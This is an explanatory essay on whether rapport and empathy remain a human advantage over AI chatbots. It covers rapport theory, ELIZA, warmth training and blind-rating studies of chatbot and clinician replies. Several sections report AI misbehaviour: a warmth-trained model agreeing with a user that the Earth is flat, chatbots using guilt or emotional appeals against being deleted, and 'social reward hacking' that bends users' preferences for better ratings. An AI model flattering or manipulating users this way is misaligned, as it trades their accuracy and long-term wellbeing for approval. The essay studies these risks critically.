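# Is rapport a lasting human advantage? The evidence on AI empathy, AI labels and models trained for warmth

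## What rapport is and how a chatbot comes to show it

Rapport is a sense of connection between two parties in conversation, marked by mutual attention, good feeling and coordination. Doctors, therapists and salespeople try to build it because people tend to confide in, and take advice from, those they feel connected to. Millions of people now use AI chatbots, programs that reply to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language, for advice, company and something close to therapy.

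Two claims about this development recur in public debate. One is that rapport will remain a human advantage, so work that depends on it will stay with people. The other is that companies can optimize AI to exploit rapport, winning users' trust and affection to benefit themselves at users' expense. Both could be true, because a chatbot might be a poor substitute for a good friend but still build enough rapport for a company to exploit a lonely person.

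### Rapport and its neighbours

*The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides rapport into three components. Mutual attentiveness is each person's interest in what the other is saying or doing. Positivity is friendliness and care on both sides. Coordination is the sense of being in sync, which shows in smooth turn-taking and few misunderstandings. Any of these can occur without the others. Teenage boys in verbal combat attend closely to each other without being friendly. People who talk over one another to tell a newcomer a funny story are friendly but badly coordinated. Strangers at a busy crosswalk coordinate their steps without feeling any interest in each other.

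On this account, rapport exists only in an interaction and is not a personality trait, although some people are adept at creating it. The useful question about a chatbot is therefore whether a person talking with it comes to feel rapport, not whether the chatbot "has" it. Researchers already use the word this way. In *Validation of a Multi-level Self-Report Rapport Scale*, Reverdy, Silem and Cassell (2026) define rapport as a sense of mutual connection and harmony, and they treat its benefits for two-party communication as well established for both humans and conversational agents. The next section covers the philosophical dispute over whether anything on the machine's side can make the connection mutual.

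The importance of each component changes as a relationship ages, except that attention matters throughout. Strangers are evaluating each other and trying to be polite, so Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal expect warmth to count heavily at first, while both sides forgive some awkwardness. People who know each other well are freer to disagree or be short with each other, and they judge the relationship more by how smoothly it runs.

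The components also differ in how easily a person can fake them. Someone who feels neither interest nor warmth can still display the cues of both, and this may lead the other person to feel rapport. Coordination is harder to fake because its cues are complex, harder to control consciously and dependent on the ability to take the other person's perspective. If the same holds for chatbots, rapport should be easiest to simulate in a first conversation and harder after weeks or months.

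That inference needs some caution, because Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal proposed a theory about people, and mainly about nonverbal behaviour such as facial expression, posture and the timing of turns. A typed chat has almost none of this, so a reply has to convey any attention and warmth through its words. But poor coordination is also less likely to show in a typed chat, where awkward pauses and mistimed interruptions go unnoticed.

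Empathy is narrower than rapport, and one person can feel it without the other returning it. Studies often divide it into understanding what another person feels (cognitive empathy), feeling it with them (emotional empathy) and caring enough to want to help (motivational empathy). If a man's father has just died after a long quarrel between them, a friend might recognise that he feels guilty as well as sad, might be saddened too, and might want to make the week easier for him. A stranger could recognise the man's feelings without sharing them or wanting to help. Medicine tends to require only this understanding. According to *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), the widely accepted meaning of empathy in healthcare is the ability to understand a patient's emotions.

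Most of the research measures perceived empathy, which is how empathetic a reply seems to a reader, whatever its author feels. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 15 comparisons of chatbots with health professionals. Eight relied on a single question with a five-point scale, and only one used a validated questionnaire. All 15 used third-party raters, who judge replies written to someone else. The wording of the questions also varied, and one study asked how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, which merges two different qualities.

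In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intent, with signals of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. They took the idea from social psychology, where warmth is people's judgement of whether someone means to help or harm them. A model's warmth is close to the positivity component of rapport, but it describes the model's replies rather than its relationship with the user.

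In psychotherapy, "working alliance" means the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. A client can have a strong alliance with a brisk therapist, or like a charming therapist without agreeing with them on the purpose of the sessions.

### The claim of a lasting human advantage

In 2017 the British health secretary asked the American physician Eric Topol to advise on how technology would change the work of National Health Service staff over the next two decades. In the resulting report, Health Education England's *The Topol Review* (2019), machines take over repetitive work, and staff spend the time they gain on tasks "considered 'uniquely human'", above all interaction and care. The review advises educators to concentrate on "essential human skills that AI and computers cannot achieve", such as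 compassion and empathy. Howcroft and colleagues quote this claim, with "cannot replicate" in place of "cannot achieve", as one of the assumptions their findings challenge.

The view remains current among professionals. BACP, the British counsellors' association, refers to the "irreplaceable human and relational elements of therapy" in *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026), a response to proposals for regulating AI in mental health care.

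"Cannot achieve" is ambiguous. It might mean that a machine feels no compassion, and no rating scale could settle that. Or it might mean that patients will notice a lack, or mind it, or do worse because of it. The second family of meanings yields four claims that researchers can test:

- People rate replies by humans higher than replies by AI when they do not know which is which.
- People value a reply more when they believe that a human wrote it.
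- People choose a human, or pay more for one, when they know who or what is on offer.
- People fare better with a human, for example with less distress or less loneliness.

These don't always go together. A buyer who cannot tell a handmade chair from a factory one may still pay more for the handmade chair, even if it is no more comfortable. Similarly, a human advantage could come entirely from knowing that a person is there, even if nothing in the words shows it.

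To separate these possibilities, researchers distinguish the source of a reply (who or what wrote it) from its label (who or what the reader believes wrote it, because the researchers said so). In a blind rating, participants rate replies from different sources without labels. In a label experiment, all participants read the same reply and only the label varies. The label penalty is the drop in ratings when a reply is labeled "AI" instead of "human".

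Studies use different scales, so reviewers often convert their results into a standardized mean difference, or SMD:

SMD = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If one set of replies averages 7 out of 10, another averages 6, and the standard deviation is 2, the SMD is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reply from the better set will score higher than one from the other set about 64% of the time, so the two sets differ but overlap a great deal.

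Experiments can't easily show whether an advantage will last, because each one tests particular models at a particular time. Better models could most easily erode a human advantage in blind ratings. Advantages that depend on the label or on choice rest on attitudes, which could soften as people get used to chatbots or harden after bad experiences. How people fare probably depends on both the models and these attitudes.

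### From ELIZA to trained warmth

People confided in computer programs long before the programs could converse well. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had developed at MIT from 1964. ELIZA scanned a typed sentence for keywords, used a template to split the sentence around the most important one, and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could match the words "you" and "me", take whatever came between them and return "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or went back to something from earlier in the conversation.

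Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a client's statements back. He chose this setting because a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. In Weizenbaum's analysis, that assumption preserves the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood", and the speaker then credits the listener with background knowledge and insight. In the terms of the rapport literature, ELIZA returned a cue of attention, and the user inferred the understanding, knowledge and insight.

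ELIZA's effect on users disturbed its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his 1966 remark that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. It also quotes his conclusion ten years later that very short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Another reaction appears in the title of IEEE Spectrum's history, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. These are anecdotes, many of them from Weizenbaum himself, and nobody ran a comparison group. They suggest that it takes very little to get people to confide. They are much weaker evidence of rapport in the full sense, since ELIZA could hardly coordinate with anyone beyond the next sentence.

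Nobody writes templates for a modern chatbot. Its manner comes from several stages of training and from decisions about the product around the model.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of human writing. That writing includes letters of condolence, advice columns and forum threads in which strangers comfort each other, along with plenty of sarcasm and abuse. The network learns the patterns in all of this writing, and at this stage it will continue a text in the same tone, whether kind or cruel.

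Supervised fine-tuning narrows this range by training the model further to imitate example replies that developers have assembled. Ibrahim and colleagues used this method to make five models warmer. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote each chatbot reply in a warmer style while trying to keep its content, and trained the models on the results. The warmer style meant expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", informal language and validation of the user's feelings. Most of the gain in measured warmth came within two passes through the data.

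Preference training uses scores instead of examples. People compare alternative replies and mark the one they prefer. Often a second model then learns to predict those preferences, so that it can score far more replies than people could read. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Nobody has to specify warmth or any other trait, because the chatbot will tend to do whatever the raters like, such as encouraging them or telling them they are right.

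Finally, a company can shape the chatbot through product choices. It can give the chatbot a name and a persona through written instructions that accompany every conversation. It can add memory, so that a reply on Thursday mentions the exam the user dreaded on Monday. Memory supplies some of the shared history on which later rapport depends. The company can also add a voice, which restores tone and timing. Howcroft and colleagues note that OpenAI advertises its voice mode as able to "respond with emotion" and to pick up on non-verbal cues.

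Companies also differ in their aims. Ibrahim and colleagues write that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic builds models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users. Replika and Character.ai design explicitly for friendship and romantic intimacy. Their products are companion apps, meaning chatbots sold for friendship, romance or emotional company. Unlike a therapist's manner, each chatbot's manner is a design decision that the company can change for all its users at once.

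### Warmth, sycophancy and manipulation

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. It is easy to confuse with warmth, and an example from Ibrahim and colleagues helps to separate the two. A user writes that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that there may be a misunderstanding and that the Earth is a sphere. The model trained for warmth replies that it is so sorry the user feels that way, and agrees that the Earth is flat.

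The sympathy in the second reply is warmth and the agreement is sycophancy. A chatbot can show either one without the other. It could offer the same sympathy and then explain that the Earth is round, or it could just reply "Correct, the Earth is flat". But the two may tend to occur together in practice, because people who want to preserve a bond often soften hard truths or tell white lies, and models learn from what people write. Ibrahim and colleagues built their experiment around this hypothesis.

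Engagement is a product maker's measure of how much and how often people use the product, such as messages sent, minutes spent or the share of users who return the next day. High engagement is not harmful in itself, since people also return to things that help them. It becomes a concern when a company trains or tunes a chatbot to increase it, because flattery might increase engagement just as usefulness does.

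Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs in a way that is hard to give up or that displaces other support. Heavy use alone does not establish it. Someone who talks to a companion app for an hour every evening but sees friends as often as before is highly engaged, while a person who uses it for fewer minutes a day may well be dependent if they have begun turning down invitations so they can stay in with the app.

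Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. When a user says goodnight, a chatbot that mentions their unfinished job application, due in the morning, gives them a reason to stay, while one that acts hurt uses guilt. Under this definition, manipulation does not have to be intended. Preference training could reward a chatbot for acting hurt simply because users stayed and rated the conversation well.

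Health Education England raised this risk in the same review that described empathy as beyond the reach of computers. It warned that AI's ability to mimic emotional responses might seem manipulative or deceptive in care settings, and said users should know whether they are communicating with a person or a machine. Disclosure addresses deception about the source, but it does much less about flattery or guilt, which can work on users who know they are talking to a chatbot.

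## Arguments for and against a permanent human advantage

A human advantage that lies in the wording of a reply will shrink as models improve. But if people value a friend's sympathy because of what the friend gave up to offer it, better wording from a model won't remove that advantage.

### Care as a costly signal

The psychologist Anat Perry defended the second view in a short 2023 article, "AI will never convey the essence of human empathy". She began by observing that people respond well to empathetic messages from AI until they learn that AI wrote them. In their critical reply, *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) quote her two explanations. One is that people who know the source no longer feel that anyone shares their pain or joy. The other is that "AI entails no emotional or time cost", so its empathy cannot show that the recipient matters.

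Perry is also a co-author of a fuller version of the cost argument, by Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Empathizing takes time, thought and emotional energy, and people have limited supplies of these.
2. People therefore ration it. They often avoid it when they can, and they favour those close to them over strangers.
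3. Someone who receives empathy can infer that they matter to the person giving it.
4. A chatbot's reply is almost free, and any other user would get an equally enthusiastic one.
5. A user who knows this cannot infer from the reply that they matter to anyone.

To conclude that people will always value human empathy more, we also have to assume that much of its value lies in the inference at step 3. That is plausible for a grieving widow, but less so for someone who wants a breathing exercise before an exam.

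Perry made this account more specific in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), proposing that genuine empathy changes what recipients expect about closeness and future commitment. The reasoning resembles ordinary updating on evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that you think a colleague is equally likely to be a real friend or merely polite. After bad news, a real friend would stay late to talk eight times in ten, and a polite colleague once in ten. If the colleague stays, the odds of friendship rise from even to eight to one. A chatbot would keep talking in every case, with every user, so this doesn't change the odds.

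Making a chatbot scarce would not fix this. If a company limited each user to one conversation a day, users would learn nothing from that about their own importance, because everyone would have the same limit.

If the costly-effort argument is right, the label penalty will persist however good the words become, even if AI wins every blind rating. The penalty should also vary with what people want. Rubin and colleagues describe patients by how much they want practical tools and how much they want human connection, and expect AI to meet the first desire much better than the second. They point out that people call crisis helplines mainly to have someone to talk to.

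However, this argument applies only where the effort is visible. Perry writes that the signal weakens when empathy becomes "cheap, automated, or outsourced", and that people devalue replies they believe AI has edited. A friend can now use AI to produce a thoughtful condolence message in ten seconds. If recipients come to suspect this, even written sympathy from humans will lose some of its value, and the human advantage may be limited to visits, phone calls and home-cooked meals.

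In *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) argue that empathic AI in medicine is "impossible, immoral, or both". Their argument depends more on the attention empathy involves than on the effort it takes. They say an empathizing clinician follows a patient's shifting emotions and imagines the situation from that patient's point of view. They cite evidence that patients who sense this disclose more of their history, trust the doctor enough to follow treatment and cope better after a cancer diagnosis. On their account, AI can only apply rules and representations to a case, and because it has no motive to help, it can care for a patient only by accident.

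They say the clinical benefits require the patient to *feel* empathized with, and their argument does not require the clinician to have any special inner experience. But whether a patient can feel this with a chatbot has to be tested by experiment, not inferred from premises about the chatbot's motives. They doubt that patients who know they are using AI would get the same benefits, but accept that this needs testing. The charge that a chatbot's success would be accidental also seems too strong. A thermostat has no motive to keep a room warm, but it does so because someone designed it to, not by accident.

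Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy". In *Preface to the 10th Anniversary edition of Reclaiming Conversation*, she writes that a machine that hears your troubles "has no stake in the conversation", takes no risk and makes no commitment. Her argument sounds like Perry's but doesn't lead to the same prediction. According to Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), Turkle has found that many people are fairly satisfied with pretend empathy even though they know it is not authentic. At a college reunion in 2024, she demonstrated ChatGPT's new voice to her classmates and warned them about it, but over the next few days they asked her to help them install it.

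If the label penalty disappeared, Turkle would see this as a sign that people had learned to be satisfied with less. Her claim about the value of human care could therefore be right even if people's preference for it did not last.

### Empathy judged by what the recipient gains

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, was the main reply to Perry. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, later explained that the title was partly clickbait. He writes in *The Anti-Anti Approach* (2024) that the paper was less about praising AI than about defending it from critiques that he and his co-authors thought were mistaken.

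Inzlicht and colleagues set aside whether AI can really be empathic and ask how its expressions of empathy affect the person receiving them. They argue that such expressions can benefit people by making them feel understood, validated and cared for, and that AI can produce them well while humans do so unreliably. People tire of empathizing, avoid it with strangers, favour their own ethnic or religious group, and sometimes treat others unfairly to help the person they feel for. The researchers gave ChatGPT prompts inspired by classic experiments on these failings and saw none of them in its responses. They conclude that AI could leave more people feeling heard.

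These were informal tests of one chatbot's text, so they are weak evidence about AI in general. The third premise matters more because it relies on the same fact as Perry's argument, that a chatbot responds to everyone without tiring. Inzlicht and colleagues see this as fairness and reliability, while Perry sees it as why the response means so little. They disagree about whether a person in distress mainly wants to be someone's priority or to get a good answer.

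People have both desires, and which matters more probably depends on the alternative. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong says, "I can text an AI at 2 a.m." At that hour, many people would have no one else to talk to, so a reply may still be much better than none, even if it doesn't show that they matter to anyone.

The label penalty might shrink as people become more familiar with AI. Inzlicht and colleagues cite evidence that people become more open to advice from AI as they have more good experiences with it, and note that people become absorbed in television characters they know to be fictional. But they call acceptance of empathic AI an open question. Their argument implies a shrinking penalty only if people's reluctance comes mostly from unfamiliarity, rather than from an accurate judgement that something is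 missing.

Tagesson and Stenseke argue more directly that attitudes to AI can change. In one experiment they cite, participants told that an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic than those told it had manipulative motives or none. They also question whether empathy needs to be scarce. In another study they cite, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more likely to hug someone from another group. Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that the people hugged would have valued the hugs less if they had known the reason for them.

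It may not matter whether the person giving empathy believes it is scarce. But someone who believes her empathy is unlimited can still have only one free evening this week, and if she spends it with a friend, the friend can infer that she values the friendship. Tagesson and Stenseke also suggest a personalized AI that treats its own user as more important than anyone else. Such an AI would at least not be equally enthusiastic about everyone. A defender of the costly-effort argument could reply that it would have favoured whoever had opened the account.

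Experiments can help separate the two explanations. If people mark down an AI-labelled explanation of a tax form as heavily as an AI-labelled condolence, they probably distrust AI in general, and that distrust might fade with familiarity. If the penalty falls mainly on condolences, and remains among people who use chatbots every day, the argument that people value sympathy for the effort behind it looks stronger. Comparing heavy users with beginners is not enough, because people who dislike AI sympathy are less likely to become heavy users.

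Perry and Inzlicht have since co-written a review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, which concludes that people still prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they have to wait for it. That finding covers only the first few years of capable chatbots.

The human advantage could also shrink without any improvement in AI if people's expectations or behavior change. Inzlicht and colleagues worry that people who get used to tireless empathy from AI will judge the restrained, conditional human kind more harshly. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people will seek and give less empathy, partly because asking another person for it is often an imposition.

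### The charge of deception

Inzlicht and colleagues agree with their critics that it is wrong to conceal that empathy comes from an AI, and they call using empathic AI without transparency "dishonest and manipulative". The harder case is a user who knows they are talking to a chatbot and still feels comforted.

Montemayor and colleagues think that simulated empathy is misleading by nature, because it triggers social responses in the recipient's brain when no one is attuned to the recipient. They discuss people with dementia, who may believe the empathy is real and benefit from it. They put respect for the person above this benefit and would look for other remedies, such as using AI to connect people with each other.

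Montemayor and colleagues are more permissive about competent patients who know they are talking to an AI, and who might reasonably use it as a smart journal to reflect on their feelings. But they object to calling this empathy. Health systems are under pressure to pay for fewer hours of human care, and the word could lead patients to expect less human care.

Turkle goes further, arguing that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception" (quoted in *Artificial Intimacy*, Cooperman's 2026 essay on Turkle's book of the same name). On this view, a notice at the top of the screen saying that the user is talking to an AI does not remove the deception, because the program still calls itself "I".

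Defenders can answer this objection by comparing chatbots to fiction. Someone who cries at a film does not falsely believe that the character exists, and nobody accuses the director of fraud. The comparison seems right about the emotion, but people rarely ask film characters for personal advice, such as whether to leave their husband. A user who responds emotionally to a chatbot may give its advice more weight than it deserves, even if they know it is an AI. The remaining objection is therefore more about influence than false belief.

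A narrower problem is that chatbots sometimes claim to share a user's feelings. In Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You*, Perry argues that when a chatbot says it feels your pain, "it's just faking it". Developers could avoid this by training models to write replies such as "that sounds exhausting", which don't claim any feelings. Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT used the language of shared feeling while also saying it could not share feelings as humans do, and they wondered how much such disclaimers matter. If replies without false claims comfort users just as much, the comfort does not depend on deception.

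### Approval and what wins it

The first two arguments take the chatbot's caring manner as given. The third starts from preference training, which favours responses that people approve of, whether or not those responses are good for them.

A simple model shows when this becomes a problem. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a user always notices how comforting a reply is (c), but notices how accurate it is (a) only with probability p. Then:

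expected approval = c + p·a

Suppose an honest reply has c = 6 and a = 4, and a flattering reply has c = 9 and a = 0. A user who noticed everything would rate the honest reply 10 and the flattering one 9. If the user notices only a fraction p of a, the honest reply gets 6 + 4p, which is more than 9 only if p is above 0.75.

| Chance of noticing accuracy (p) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
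| 0.2 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 9 |

The threshold is the comfort the honest reply loses (3) divided by the accuracy it gains (4). If a more tactful writer could raise the honest reply's comfort to 8 without losing accuracy, p would only have to exceed 0.25. So the model allows a reply to be both warm and honest. Flattery does better when it is the easier way to provide comfort and users often miss what it leaves out.

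The result also depends on how approval is counted. When raters choose between the two replies, as in preference training, those who notice accuracy prefer the honest reply, 10 to 9, and those who miss it prefer the flattering one, 9 to 6. The honest reply therefore wins most comparisons once p exceeds 0.5. The model leaves out users who recognize flattery and resent it, and including them would favor the honest reply. The model also gives bad advice a value of zero, though such advice may do harm.

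Emotional advice tends to have a low p. A programmer who asks for code can run it and see an error within seconds. A woman who asks whether to confront her sister about their mother's will may wait months to learn whether the advice was good, and even then she won't know what would have happened otherwise. She has told only her side of the story, so neither she nor the chatbot can easily see what is missing. If she rates the reply, she does so while she is still upset and wants to be right.

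Feeling close to the chatbot could lower p further. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that standard approaches to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, usually treat a person's goals as set before the conversation starts and unchanged by it. But in a continuing relationship, the AI influences what the person wants and how they judge its replies. Kirk and colleagues therefore call for *socioaffective alignment*, which means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for the influence that the AI and its user have on each other. In terms of the model, a user who grows attached may start to care more about comfort and become worse at noticing errors.

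Kirk and colleagues call the resulting failure "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means that a system scores well on its stated objective by unintended means, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to create more mess to clean up. In the social version, an AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. Their examples include flattery and emotional appeals against deleting an app. They suggest that it may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because there is then no attacker to guard against.

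It is less clear what would count as good alignment. Kirk and colleagues identify three dilemmas. Should a chatbot satisfy the user's present wishes, or challenge them for the sake of the user's future self? How can users make their own choices when the AI is influencing their preferences? And how should they balance an AI companion's support against their need for other people? The approval model doesn't resolve these dilemmas. It assumes that accuracy is good for the user, but a person who has just lost a child may be right to want comfort first and accuracy later.

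Developers could still raise p. They could ask users a month later whether the advice had helped, and base the model's reward on those answers instead of immediate ratings. Some users would never reply, though, and others would credit the chatbot for improvements that were due to luck. Experienced therapists could rate transcripts, since they are more likely to spot a reply that feeds a client's avoidance. But they would know only what the user had typed, and they may enjoy warm prose as much as anyone. Reputation could help if independent testers published how often each product flattered its users, but it works poorly when the harm is private and the users are satisfied.

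Unlike the other two arguments, the approval argument implies that models trained on approval should do well in blind ratings of empathy and be most prone to flattery where users are least able to judge the advice. High ratings would then be weak evidence that people fare better. This is a problem for the recipient-centred argument if it equates what recipients gain with how they feel about a reply. Inzlicht and colleagues avoid that mistake, warning that unconditional empathy could validate someone's desire to exploit the people close to them.

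### The same test for human professionals

The approval model applies to people as well as machines. A private therapist with empty appointments, a tutor whom parents rehire each month and a doctor whose bonus depends on patient satisfaction all have reasons to please. A therapist may lose a client by telling him that his account of his divorce leaves out his drinking. Where clients cannot judge the service, the model predicts that human providers will flatter them, as fortune-tellers have long done.

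Professionals often work under conditions that raise p or make approval less important. A supervisor may review a therapist's cases, a licensing board can punish serious failures, and a doctor who sees the same patient for years will see some results of earlier advice. A salaried nurse earns the same when a patient is annoyed with her. Many professionals also want their clients to recover, and will put up with some anger to help them do so.

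A therapist also learns from far less feedback than an AI developer, perhaps from a few hundred clients, and can change her manner only within limits. A developer can compare millions of replies and adjust a model that serves all its users, so even a small bias toward flattery in the ratings can have a large effect. Faults are also easier to repair, because one adjustment reaches every user.

If the approval argument is right, some of the human advantage comes more from institutions and incentives than from being human. An unsupervised life coach paid by the session may have little of that advantage. A chatbot trained on clinicians' judgements, by a company that earns nothing from longer conversations, might be more candid than the coach.

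## Blind ratings of written replies by AI and by professionals

Since 2023, researchers have asked raters to compare replies from chatbots with replies from doctors, nurses, therapists and crisis volunteers, without telling them who wrote each one. The raters usually score the human replies lower, although they should score them higher if genuine sympathy showed in the wording. Nearly all of these studies used short written replies and third-party raters.

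### Doctors on a Reddit forum

The best-known early comparison used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people post medical questions and volunteers answer them. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 195 questions, each answered by a doctor whose credentials the forum's moderators had checked. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they gave it each question in a new session. They then removed phrases that revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", put the two replies in random order and had three health professionals judge each pair.

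The judges rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. One user had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor wrote that it sounded as if the user would be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT's reply began with "I'm sorry to hear that", explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, and ended with reassurance that blindness was unlikely. The judges gave ChatGPT's reply 4.67 out of 5 for empathy and the doctor's reply 2.33.

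The study is stronger evidence that the doctors were curt than that the chatbot was moving. The doctors were answering strangers for free, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for the chatbot's. The judges had co-written the study, so they knew what it was testing and may have recognised the chatbot's style. Even so, more than half of the chatbot's replies were rated below "empathetic".

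*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) repeated the comparison with raters from outside the research team. The researchers gave each of 1,454 American adults one question and one reply, drawn from 65 of the same exchanges, and asked them to imagine being the patient. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors' 2.60. Participants were told, not always truthfully, whether a doctor or a chatbot had written the reply, and the chatbot's replies scored higher under either label. So the original result did not depend on using judges from the research team, or on showing them a long reply next to a short one.

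Ayers and colleagues' judges also thought the chatbot gave better information, but not every study has found this. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions about drug treatment from health professionals. The physicians' answers were much better, and ChatGPT's contained factual errors three to eight times as often.

### Fifteen comparisons, pooled

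Howcroft and colleagues searched for every study up to November 2024 that compared a chatbot's empathy with that of health professionals, using questions or messages from real patients. In 13 of the 15 studies they found, at least one chatbot scored higher on empathy than the professionals, by a statistically significant margin. Both exceptions were in dermatology. In one, dermatologists outscored ChatGPT. In the other, researchers counted phrases expressing appreciation, acknowledgement or compassion, and dermatologists used more of them than Med-PaLM 2, a medical model that had not been instructed to use empathetic language.

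The reviewers could combine results from thirteen studies, including one of the two dermatology studies. The pooled standardised mean difference (SMD) was 0.87 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20.

Like the SMD of 0.5 in the first section, this figure implies a certain chance that a randomly chosen AI reply will outscore a randomly chosen human one. To work it out, suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, *s*, and that the AI average is 0.87*s* higher. Draw one score from each set and subtract the human score from the AI score. Over many draws, this difference averages 0.87*s*. Its standard deviation is √(*s*² + *s*²), or about 1.41*s*, because both scores vary. The AI reply wins whenever the difference is above zero, and zero lies 0.87 ÷ 1.41 = 0.62 standard deviations below the average difference. About 73% of a bell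 curve lies above that point. In general:

chance that the AI reply scores higher = Φ(SMD ÷ √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its average.

The ends of the confidence interval correspond to chances of 65% and 80%. The assumptions behind these figures are only roughly true. Most of the studies used five-point scales, on which ties are common, and human replies may well vary more than AI ones. Some researchers, including Ayers and colleagues, also averaged several judges' scores for each reply. Averaging narrows the spread of scores, which raises the SMD without any change in the individual ratings.

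A bigger problem is that the studies' results are inconsistent. Howcroft and colleagues report an I² of 97%, which means that an estimated 97% of the variation among results comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. The table shows seven of the pooled studies, with the last column calculated from the formula above.

| Questions or messages | Human writers | Model | SMD | Chance that AI scores higher |
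|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complaints | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| Reddit medical questions | Volunteer doctors | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
| Online mental health questions | Licensed professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Queries at a hospital reception | Nurses | GPT-3.5, supervised | 0.79 | 71% |
| Messages to patients' own clinicians | Doctors, nurses and other staff | GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
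| Questions about multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Messages to patients' own dermatologists | Dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

With this much variation, the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. A rough forecast based on Howcroft and colleagues' figures for the nine GPT-4 studies gives the effect in a new setting a 95% chance of falling between about −0.1 and 2.1, assuming true effects follow a bell curve across settings. AI would probably be rated higher than professionals, but the difference could be anything from negligible to very large.

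The pooled SMD was 1.03 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for GPT-3.5, and the GPT-3.5 figure was not statistically significant. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance, so it is not clear evidence that better models widen the lead.

A newer review, Richter (2026), *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, mostly covers the same evidence as Howcroft and colleagues' review. It included ten studies and pooled four of them, for an SMD of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60), but six of the ten, and three of the four, were already in the earlier review. The pooled effect is also larger than the earlier review's figures would suggest. Howcroft and colleagues calculated SMDs of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for the three pooled studies that the reviews share, and Richter describes the fourth as showing essentially no difference. Counting the fourth as zero, the plain average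 is about 0.6, so the two reviews must have calculated the effects differently.

In that fourth study, gastroenterologists and ChatGPT answered questions about inflammatory bowel disease, and their empathy scores were almost identical, at 3.95 and 3.98 out of 5. Richter suggests that these doctors may have written fairly empathetic replies, which left the chatbot little room to do better.

### Who did the rating, and who wrote the replies

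All the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' review were third parties, so any report that patients found AI more empathetic than their own doctors is wrong. Some of the raters were patients, but they judged replies to other people. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, for example, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a German advice website and told ChatGPT to answer as if it were a physician. According to Richter, 64 patients gave ChatGPT's replies an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the human experts' replies 2.70.

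A bystander can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but the patient also knows whether it addressed the fear behind her question. A woman asking about chest pain, for example, may be afraid because her father died of a heart attack at her age. Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence that health professionals and their patients rate empathy differently, so the patients who asked the questions might have scored the replies differently, though it is hard to guess in which direction. A frightened patient might be more grateful than a bystander for a warm reply, or quicker to notice that it could have been sent to anyone.

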